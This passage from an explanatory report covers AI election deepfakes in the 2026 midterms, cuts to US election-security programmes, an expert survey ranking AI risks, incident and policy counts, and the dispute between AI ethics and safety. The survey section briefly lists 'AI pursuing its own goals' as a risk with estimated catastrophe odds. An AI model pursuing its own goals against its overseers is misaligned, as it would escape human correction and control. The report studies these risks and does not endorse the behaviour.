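A high rating shows that a story spread far enough for politicians or fact-checkers to respond, but not whether it changed opinions. Renée DiResta, who used to lead research at the Stanford Internet Observatory, calls the effect on public opinion an open question in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026).

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI much more openly in the American midterms of November 2026. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137m, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project considers these figures almost certainly too low. The dollar figures are the value of the advertisements, not what campaigns paid for AI, and they don't show whether the advertisements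 worked.

Many of the advertisements were attacks. One showed a Republican candidate embracing Hillary Clinton, and another a Democrat laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Many states have laws on political deepfakes, but most only require campaigns to disclose that they used AI, according to The American Prospect (2026). In the same article, Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged platforms to renew their 2024 commitments.

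In tests by the Brennan Center between February and August, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. But most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated it themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, according to the law firm WilmerHale. AI fakes are therefore unlikely to have decided who controls Congress, though they could have mattered in a close local race. The available reports on AI advertising mostly date from before the vote, so they can't settle this.

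### Are the fears overblown?

Some researchers think the alarm about AI misinformation was mistaken from the start. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the supply of false stories was never the main limit on misinformation. People who want to believe something bad about an opponent can already find plenty of material, so making fakes easier to produce adds little. Schneier agrees, and thinks people often share political stories to show which side they are on.

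The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* adds that the alarm itself can do harm by distracting from other problems and leading to poor laws. Constant warnings about manipulated elections may also reduce people's trust in democracy.

There are good replies to parts of this argument. David Rand, a senior author on both the Science and Nature studies, told Scientific American that the results contradict the common view that political opinions are extremely hard to change. The argument about supply applies better to fake videos than to chatbots, because chatbots answer each person's objections. The 2024 evidence is already old. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race in 2026, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary.

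Fakes can also do harm without persuading anyone. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters will start to doubt genuine recordings. A politician caught on tape can then claim the tape is fake. Counting viral deepfakes doesn't measure this kind of harm.

As sceptics predicted, fake images and recordings have so far had much less effect than people feared in 2024. Chatbots are a more serious concern, but mainly if campaigns can get large numbers of voters to talk to them.

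### Closures and cuts in the United States

The main American losses began before the second Trump administration and grew quickly after it took office.

| Body | What happened | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Lost its leaders and wound down its election work by June 2024 | – |
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Closed in December 2024 when Congress let its authority lapse; its successor closed in April 2025 | About 120 staff and $61m a year |
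| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | The attorney general disbanded it in February 2025 | – |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Put election staff on leave in February 2025 and cut funding for two information-sharing centres in March | 17 staff and about $10m a year |
| National Science Foundation | Began ending grants on misinformation and other subjects in April 2025 | 402 grants worth $233m in the first round, on all subjects |
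| Foreign Malign Influence Center | The director of national intelligence announced in August 2025 that she would shrink it | – |

The amounts shouldn't be added together. The Global Engagement Center dealt with propaganda aimed at people abroad, while CISA's centres warned state and local officials about hacking. The science foundation's $233m includes many grants that had nothing to do with false information, so it is a poor measure of how much money misinformation research lost.

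Stanford denied that it was dismantling its observatory, saying that the founding grants were running out and that work on child safety would continue. The newsletter Platformer, which reported the wind-down, also described lawsuits and congressional investigations that had cost the university millions of dollars in legal fees. The expiring grants and the pressure from lawsuits and investigations probably both contributed to the wind-down.

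By October 2026, federal cooperation with states and technology companies had weakened, according to sources in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Meanwhile, foreign operatives could produce deceptive messages more cheaply.

### The censorship dispute

Much of the dispute concerns the Election Integrity Partnership, which the Stanford observatory and the University of Washington led during the 2020 election. Its researchers and students looked for false claims about voting and reported some of them to social media companies. According to the partnership's own report, platforms acted on about 35% of the links it sent them, removing 13% of the total and mostly putting warning labels on the other 22%.

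Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee called this censorship by proxy. They argued that federal officials couldn't lawfully suppress political speech themselves, so they worked with universities that would ask companies to do it. Critics also objected to the term "malinformation", which CISA used for information that is based on fact but misleads or harms people. They argued that officials have too much power if they can treat true statements as threats.

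The researchers replied that they had studied public posts and published their methods and results. They had no power to remove anything, and the companies took no action on most of the links. The researchers also argued that reporting a post is a form of speech, and that politicians were blaming them for decisions the companies had made under their own rules.

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, in June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the people suing the government had no right to bring the case, because they hadn't shown that officials caused the restrictions on their posts. The Court therefore didn't decide whether the government had broken the law.

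The critics have a stronger case against the government than against the universities. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2024 that White House officials had repeatedly pressed his company to remove posts about Covid-19, including jokes. Officials, unlike universities, can punish a company that refuses, so a request from them may not feel voluntary. Still, the partnership took reports from government bodies as well as finding posts itself, which made it harder for the public to tell research from official pressure.

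Agencies could have answered this criticism by no longer reporting lawful posts, while still sharing warnings about hacking. Universities could have studied false claims without sending them to platforms. The cuts went further and affected work that had little to do with online posts.

### What has replaced the lost work

Europe has expanded its support for this work. The European Commission's Democracy Shield, announced in November 2025, includes a network of fact-checkers and a centre to coordinate member states' defences against foreign manipulation. European law also lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms. An earlier fund, to which Google pledged €25m over five years, already supported fact-checking and research. These programmes focus on Europe, so they replace little of what American election officials lost.

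Philanthropies have filled some gaps. Humanity AI's pledge covers democracy, though its first open competition did not. AI safety funders have taken a particular interest in persuasion. Coefficient Giving paid for the eight-week study by Velez and colleagues, and researchers from the British AI Security Institute worked on all three of Hackenburg's studies. Despite its narrower remit, the institute can still study persuasion as a capability of advanced models.

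This support suits experiments better than daily election work. Misinformation was already a small topic at the main AI conferences, and a county clerk won't learn from a new study of chatbots that someone is attacking the voter database. CISA's funding used to help pay for warnings of such attacks. The non-profit that provided them has since started charging for membership, which is hardest on the small counties that have the least money for security.

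## Do the resources match the risks?

Resources and risks are poorly matched in at least one area. Experts rate the concentration of power through AI among the most serious risks of the next five years, but few AI policy documents deal with it. In most other areas, the answer depends on how risk is measured. Ordinary failures, fraud and discrimination stand out in reports of harm, while experts rank dangerous capabilities and weapons first. For military AI, most of the figures needed for a comparison don't exist.

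### What 272 experts expected

The most detailed comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 risks in the MIT repository's list over the five years to September 2030.

They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. This is meant to remove disagreements that come from misreading a question and to stop people from deferring to the most senior person. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

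For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1m |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1m to $100m |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100m to $10bn |
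| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100bn or more |

The other eight include damage to privacy, civil rights and the environment. For democracy, the catastrophic level is global democratic collapse or a lasting authoritarian takeover. Any one kind of harm is enough to reach a level.

The researchers ranked the risks by mean severity:

mean severity = 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + 3 × *p*₃ + 4 × *p*₄ + 5 × *p*₅,

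where *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the probabilities of the five levels. They also reported the average of *p*₅, the chance of a catastrophe, in two scenarios. In one, governments and companies carry on as they are. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
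| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | 71 |
| Environmental harm | Over 10% | 12% | 34 |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% | 66 |

Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, competitive dynamics and false information have the highest mean severity, between 3.44 and 3.49. The experts gave AI pursuing its own goals a higher chance of catastrophe than two of these risks but a lower mean severity, so they must also have given more weight to its mild outcomes.

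Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five still did, and no risk fell below 5%. The probability for competitive dynamics fell by the largest proportion, from 16.6% to 7%. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the measures short, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a strict licensing law. Comparing the two scenarios therefore gives only a rough idea of how much good policy could achieve.

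### How far to trust the estimates

The panel was not a random sample of people who know about AI. Members from North America and Europe made up 79% of it, and only nine members worked at a leading AI company. Some experts volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people the team could track as directly invited or referred, 163 took part. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to complete three surveys about its dangers.

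Experts also rated only the risks they claimed expertise in. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but it means each risk was rated only by people who chose to work on it. The figure for environmental harm comes from just 34 people.

The panel disagreed a lot about the worst outcomes, which the averages don't show. An average of 20% could mean that everyone answered 20%, or that a fifth of the panel answered 80% and the rest 5%. The averages themselves are also very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation, so the order of the top few risks means little.

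The threshold for a catastrophe is also low in some ways and high in others. It equates a loss of $100bn with a million deaths, or $100,000 a life. If experts added up losses over the five years, a risk could reach $100bn without any single disaster. One panellist thought it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20bn a year with pragmatic measures, and at that rate it would reach the threshold in five years. The threshold was only $10bn in a pilot, but some risks already cost more than that each year. Raising it to $100bn left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50bn doesn't belong to any level.

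Another panellist asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. The alternative is an expensive blood test, which the patients' insurance might not cover. Experts who interpreted the question differently could give very different answers even if they agreed on all the facts.

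Some of the categories overlap. If AI helps someone to make a biological weapon, the harm fits both dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks, so the two highest estimates partly describe the same events. This makes it impossible to combine the figures. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

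If the estimates were all for the same few events, the combined chance could be as low as the largest single estimate, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

Professional and amateur forecasters give much lower numbers. Estimates from forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. But at least one tournament counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the panel's pessimism. The researchers also describe their results as "within an order of magnitude" of estimates on forecasting platforms, but this is weak support because a 20% risk is within an order of magnitude of a 2% risk. Earlier research found that specialists often give far higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters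 with good records do.

The panel may have been too optimistic about some risks, though. It finished before Anthropic gave companies access to Mythos and before the number of recorded software flaws doubled, so its estimate for cyberattacks doesn't account for a year of rapid change.

The broad ranking is more useful than the percentages. If all the experts exaggerate to a similar degree, the risks near the top still belong above those near the bottom. But the ranking also depends on the scale used. When all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth of 24, but it ranked only 20th by severity. Overreliance includes emotional dependence on chatbots, and loneliness or weaker friendships are hard to place on a scale of deaths, dollars and rights, so the low severity rank may reflect the scale more than the problem. The severity ratings also came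 from a smaller group of experts than the top concerns did.

### Harm that people have already reported

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems reportedly caused harm or nearly did. In July 2026 it gave a breakdown by risk domain for 988 incidents:

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| AI system failures | 261 | 26% |
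| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harm | 40 | 4% |

The last row is the total minus the other rows. Of the 283 incidents of misuse, 193 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and 84 were disinformation, surveillance or influence campaigns. That leaves six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm combined. Of the 261 system failures, 253 were cases of AI not working well enough, which leaves eight for all other kinds of failure, including dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals.

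The experts' two greatest fears account for at most 14 of 988 incidents. A donor who divided money in proportion to incidents would give 0.6% to cyberattacks and weapons and 26% to unreliable systems. This would be a poor way to prepare for a catastrophe, because a one-off disaster that could kill a million people will look harmless in the records until it happens.

Incident counts are not a reliable measure of present harm. Volunteers and specialists compile the reports, largely from news coverage, so the counts leave out harms that journalists don't notice. A job applicant whom a hiring program rejects unfairly may never learn that the program existed. A military targeting error may stay secret, and wealth concentrates slowly, with no single event to report.

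A single editor's choices can change the totals too. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. Of the 25 in the political influence group, 14 are from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, the editor, had noticed reports of AI videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

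Each incident also counts once, however serious it was. That list has one entry for the strike on the school in Minab and one for a college graduation at which an AI system skipped or mispronounced students' names.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative tries to add the missing information by having a language model rate each incident's severity. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two people independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Newer models agreed with the pair's final decisions at least as well as the two people had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard.

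Trends may be slightly more informative than totals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving unreliable systems fell. Around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, voices or video. Better fakes are a likely cause, but reporters may also have become more interested in fakes.

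### What policy documents cover

Lawmakers' attention is also a resource. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Governance Map uses a language model to compare more than 1,000 laws, standards and other policy documents with the same 24 risks. The documents come from the 23 March 2026 version of an archive kept by CSET, a Georgetown research centre.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, attacks on AI systems, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency are among the five risks covered by the most documents. The five covered by the fewest are AI welfare, interacting AI systems, the devaluation of human work and culture, power centralisation and environmental harm. "Governance failure" ranked near the top for coverage, but the *AI Governance Map* page warns against using that result because the model misapplied the category. It may have counted any document about governance as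 covering governance failure.

The pattern makes sense because legislators have decades of experience with privacy law and product standards, and they can extend those rules to AI. They have no comparable rules for an economy in which a few companies own the systems that do most of the work.

Most of the documents are American, many are federal, and many are only proposals, so a bill that never passed can count as much as a law in force. The model also tends to record coverage where a document merely uses the language of governance. The map is therefore a better guide to what people in and around the American government write about than to how well the law protects anyone.

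A smaller study, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), also scores how strong the rules are. It rates 21 prominent laws, frameworks and company policies on 29 risks, giving 0 if a document doesn't address a risk, 1 if it mentions it, 2 if it contains specific provisions, and 3 if it also provides for enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Economic and systemic risks scored lowest, at 0.30, and alignment and control scored highest, at 1.04, barely above the score for a mention. The scores are one person's judgement, but the documents include the EU's AI Act and company policies, so the weak coverage of economic risks isn't limited to American bills.

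### The areas side by side

The table combines these measures with Silva and Oduro's paper counts and Manifund's funding list. It has separate rows for ordinary failures and for severe harm from advanced AI, and an extra row for power and jobs, which the usual five areas leave out. Coverage is "high" for the five risks that appear in the most policy documents, "low" for the five that appear in the fewest, and "middle" for the rest.

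| Area | Conference papers, 2020–25 | Philanthropic money, 2025 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, as estimated in 2025 | Incidents, July 2026 | Policy coverage, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | Unknown | Unknown | Over 5% | 253 | High |
| Severe harm from advanced AI | 2,182 | About $566m | 21.5% (dangerous capabilities) | At most 8 | Middle |
| Ethics | 4,226, including misinformation | Unknown; one pledge averages $100m a year | Over 5% (discrimination) | 219 (discrimination and toxicity) | High for privacy and transparency, middle for discrimination |
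| Cybersecurity | 549, also counted under severe harm | Unknown | 21.0%, together with weapons | 193 (fraud and manipulation), 6 (cyberattacks and weapons) | High for attacks on AI systems |
| Military AI | Unknown | Unknown | 21.0%, together with cyberattacks | Unknown | Unknown |
| Misinformation and elections | 187 | Unknown | 12.8% (false information) | 109, plus 84 for disinformation and surveillance | Middle |
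| Power and jobs | 58 on labour; power unknown | Unknown | 18.0% (power centralisation) | At most 40 | Low for power, middle for inequality |

The columns use different units, so the figures in a row can't be added up. The rows also overlap. The money column leaves out governments and companies, which probably pay for most work on ordinary failures and cybersecurity, so a blank there doesn't mean zero spending.

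### Gaps that appear on several measures

The evidence for a gap between risk and resources is strongest for power concentration. The experts ranked it third for the chance of catastrophe, and it came second when the whole panel chose its top concerns. Of all the experts, 23.5% put it in their top three, so the worry isn't confined to the 80 who specialise in it. But policy documents seldom cover it, as Franklin's separate scores also indicate, and Silva and Oduro's list of research topics has no category for it.

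The real gap in the law is smaller than the map suggests, because competition, tax and employment law already limit the power of large companies, and the map leaves out such laws unless they deal directly with AI. But those laws were written for companies that need workers and customers, and the panel mentions advantages that reinforce themselves, such as profits that pay for more computing power. Few AI researchers seem to be studying whether ordinary competition law can cope with such advantages.

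Private spending is unlikely to close this gap. The panel judged that AI users and the general public are the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, while the developers of general-purpose AI and governments are the most responsible for dealing with them. The people exposed to these risks can't easily pay to reduce them, and the companies that could reduce them profit from the AI that creates them.

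Environmental harm seems to have a similar gap. Its estimate stayed at 12% with pragmatic measures, but policy documents rarely cover it, and only 33 conference papers address environmental and societal impact. However, this high estimate comes from the smallest group of raters in the study, so funders should get another assessment of the gap before reallocating money.

The evidence for a shortage is weaker for misinformation. Together with disinformation and surveillance, it accounts for about a fifth of the incidents, and false information is among the experts' five most severe risks, yet it has only 187 papers. But both the incident count and the paper count are shaky. The Kosovo cases show how easily an editor can raise the number of incidents, and the paper count excludes Science and Nature, where the main experiments on AI persuasion appeared. The evidence is stronger for practical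 election support, because American agencies have closed or cut programmes that existed a few years ago.

### Gaps that depend on one measure

The most common complaint is that severe future harm gets too much money and present harm too little. Whether that is right depends almost entirely on whether one relies on incidents or on the experts' estimates. A rough calculation using the panel's 21.5% probability and a $100bn loss gives an expected loss of $21.5bn over five years, or $4.3bn a year, nearly eight times what the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025. If the panel's probability is ten times too high, the expected loss is $430m a year, which is less than those funders gave. A catastrophe could cost far more than $100bn, and how much to spend also depends on how far the money would reduce the risk.

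There may be another gap within safety research. Experts consider dangerous capabilities the most likely source of catastrophe, but only 11 of the conference papers are about testing for them. Such tests may appear only in company reports, so a funder should check those before concluding that the topic is neglected.

In cybersecurity, research may not match reported harm, since most of the conference papers are about attacks on AI models, whereas most reported misuse is fraud and manipulation of people. The claim about misuse is based only on the incident count, whose fraud category also includes cheating at school and fake sexual images. The table also leaves out what banks and phone companies spend on preventing fraud.

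The table can't show whether there is a gap for military AI. The panel rated national security as one of the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, but its list of risks put autonomous weapons in the same category as computer hacking. In an earlier version of the governance map, which CSET helped to build, national security was among the sectors with the most coverage. But a document that calls for the armed forces to adopt AI faster can count as coverage, so coverage is not evidence of attention to safety. Governments hold most of the missing figures, including what they spend on testing and how often their systems fail.

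## Do the areas compete for attention and money?

The areas compete in some places, but there is little evidence that concern about extinction has taken much attention or money from work on present harms. In experiments, people who read warnings about extinction stayed worried about bias and job losses. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on grants, hiring or legislation, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

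### The distraction argument

Critics who think that extinction gets too much attention often make an argument with three premises:

1. Society has a fixed amount of money and attention for dealing with AI's harms.
2. Work on extinction and work on present harms draw on the same supply.
3. When they compete, present harms lose.

If all three are true, every article, grant or law about extinction leaves less attention and money for people AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call this "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger.

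The argument became popular in 2023, after the open letter on pausing AI and the statement on extinction. That June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gave two reasons for concern. One is that fear of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The other is that this fear lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. These reasons are more about power than budgets, since executives could gain influence this way even if spending on present harms went up.

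Gebru and Torres (2024) make a more radical case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (which stresses the moral importance of the far future). Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AI with general, human-like abilities has roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They say many of its supporters still hold discriminatory attitudes and use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. If so, money for preventing extinction may support the same movement that builds harmful systems. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build AI for defined tasks instead, because people can develop safety protocols for those.

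A risk could be real even if some of the people who first described it had ugly views. Still, Gebru and Torres have a point about incentives. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement on extinction, but their companies kept racing to build more capable models.

People on the safety side have a different complaint, that engineers can't do much with ethics research. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. A call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right, but a programmer can't work out from it what to change in a model. This is fair criticism of some work but not of the whole field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) attributes to ethics researchers methods such as audits that detect bias and standard documents that describe a dataset or model to its users. Safety researchers also struggle to turn their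 aims into code, since nobody has a formula for "human values".

### Does one side's gain have to be the other's loss?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström questions the idea of a fixed supply. Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, points out that attention to one field can increase interest in the wider subject, and that some of this interest may spill over to its neighbour. The amount that ethics receives is

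ethics' amount = total for both fields × ethics' share,

so ethics gains whenever the total grows by a larger factor than its share shrinks.

At the main AI conferences, ethics accounted for 318 of the 352 safety and ethics papers in 2020, or 90%, by Silva and Oduro's count. By 2025 its share had fallen to 49%, behind safety, but the total had grown sevenfold, so the number of ethics papers had almost quadrupled. The conferences themselves nearly tripled in size, and ethics might have grown even faster if nobody had worked on safety. Still, the counts rule out the simplest version of the argument that the areas compete, in which each new safety paper replaces an ethics paper.

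Some resources are fixed, at least for a while. The Bletchley summit lasted two days, and three of its four discussions of risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Experienced researchers are also scarce in the short term, because training new ones takes years.

Competition for philanthropic money is less obvious, because the largest donors for catastrophic risk and for ethics are mostly different organisations with different aims. If Coefficient Giving closed its AI safety programme, it would probably move the money to another of its causes, such as biosecurity, and not to audits of hiring software. The areas are more likely to compete for donors who haven't yet chosen a cause, such as employees who have become rich from AI shares, and for money within a government agency or company that has one budget for everything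 to do with AI.

### What people think after reading about extinction

The best test of the distraction argument so far concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

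One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as bias, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

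The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about extinction differed from those of the control group:

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
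| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" means that chance could easily explain the difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make three or four of them look true, so the researchers adjusted their results for the number of tests.

The headlines about extinction made people take that danger more seriously but didn't consistently reduce their concern about anything else. Only one result supports the distraction argument, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. After adjustment, it narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051), and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

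Häggström cites an earlier, much smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. Its 82 participants answered questions about AI safety and AI bias in different orders, and those who thought about safety first were more supportive of policies against bias.

This evidence doesn't settle the matter even for public opinion, for two reasons. First, Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, so they didn't measure the effect of a newspaper running a story about extinction in place of one about a biased benefits system. Second, the rating scales let people give ten out of ten to both kinds of harm, so the ratings don't show how people would divide a limited budget between them.

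Warning about extinction may not be a good way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that these warnings haven't led to lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction is less likely to crowd out other subjects than critics fear, and people who want stricter rules for advanced AI have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

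### Grants, hiring and legislation

Public opinion affects budgets only indirectly. Foundation staff decide on grants, and they know far more about AI than someone who has just read five headlines. Company managers decide whom to hire. Politicians respond to voters, but also to lobbyists and party leaders, and they have limited time to pass laws. Any of these groups could neglect present harms even if the public remained worried about them.

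Häggström wrote in 2024 that nobody had established whether the areas compete for attention and resources in general, and no later study seems to have tracked grants or hiring. A preliminary comparison he cites found that ethics gained attention and resources over the rest of 2023, after the two public letters. Häggström warns that other causes could explain this. GPT-4 came out that March and increased interest in almost everything to do with AI.

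Two Ford Foundation grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, fit this picture. The first, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. The second, in August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, was $1.33m over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Grants to a single recipient are weak evidence, but the debate about extinction didn't stop one of the main donors to AI ethics from giving more.

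The evidence on hiring gives the distraction argument more support. Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies' research has shifted towards alignment and testing before release, and away from problems in use, such as bias. A company has a limited number of researchers at any time, so this looks like competition. However, alignment research also helps a model follow instructions, which makes it easier to sell, so the companies may have moved people to make money rather than to prevent extinction. The safety side has also lost out to commercial priorities. For example, OpenAI never gave its team on superhuman AI the computing power it had promised.

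On legislation, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest reply to the distraction argument. It notes that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians continued to act on present harms, but not what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

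Swoboda and colleagues also answer the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2bn, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They add that frightening politicians would be a risky strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation. These are good reasons to doubt the claim, but they don't disprove it. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter on pausing AI.

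The British AI Security Institute's 2025 decision not to focus on bias is a better example for the critics, though the institute also took on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms. In the United States, the best-documented losses, such as the misinformation grants that the National Science Foundation ended, have political causes. There is no sign that the agency ended them to pay for work on extinction risk.

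A better test would follow funders who support both kinds of work. Researchers could compare these funders' ethics grants before and after spring 2023 with their grants in fields the AI debate didn't affect. They could do the same with job advertisements at AI companies. Without such a comparison, people who say that talk of extinction is a distraction are partly guessing, and so are people who deny this.

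### Two fields that seldom work together

In Roytburg and Miller's map of 6,442 conference papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same field. This statistic is called homophily:

homophily = links within a group ÷ all links.

Of the co-author links that included a safety researcher, 73.5% joined two safety researchers. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. These percentages imply that of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. About 83 of every 100 links are therefore within a group, compared with roughly 50 if people chose co-authors without regard to their field.

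The separation between specialists is real, but the measure hides a large middle group. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields and were counted as "mixed". The three published percentages are consistent only if every author belongs to one side or the other, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. The "mixed" label is also easy to get, since someone with several papers on jailbreaks could receive it because of one paper that mentions facial recognition.

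Roytburg and Miller also say that 5% of papers provide more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their results give this figure for authors, not papers. They paired safety researchers with ethics researchers and found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each pair. The best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with the two fields, since a few people are very well connected in almost any profession.

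The co-author data also suggest that ethics researchers are not closely connected to one another. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connects 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, slightly less than the 16.9% of pairs with one ethics researcher and one safety researcher. The cross-field figure is 21.5% when the field labels are assigned at random.

The separation between the fields doesn't show that they compete. It could come from rivalry, but it could also come from different skills and interests. Heart surgeons seldom write papers with dentists, but that doesn't mean they take money from each other. Two laboratories that often publish together may apply for the same grant every year.

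Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for hostility more directly. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, including many that safety laboratories had published outside conferences. A language model then scored each paper for how much it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores put each paper into one of four groups:

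| How the paper treats the other field | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: hardly discusses it | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence: includes its concerns without examining disagreements | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging: addresses disagreements and looks for joint solutions | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation: rejects or tries to discredit it | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

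The public quarrel hardly appears in the research. Fewer than one paper in a hundred attacks the other field, and ethics researchers wrote most of those that do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension, but their scores don't show why researchers disengage. Someone who tests a loan program for bias, for example, has little reason to discuss superintelligence. The scores are also rough, since agreement on them was modest at first (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas) and improved partly because the researchers revised some of their own scores after reading the model's reasons.

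They also found seven concerns that both fields share:

- systems that people can't explain or interpret
- badly specified requirements
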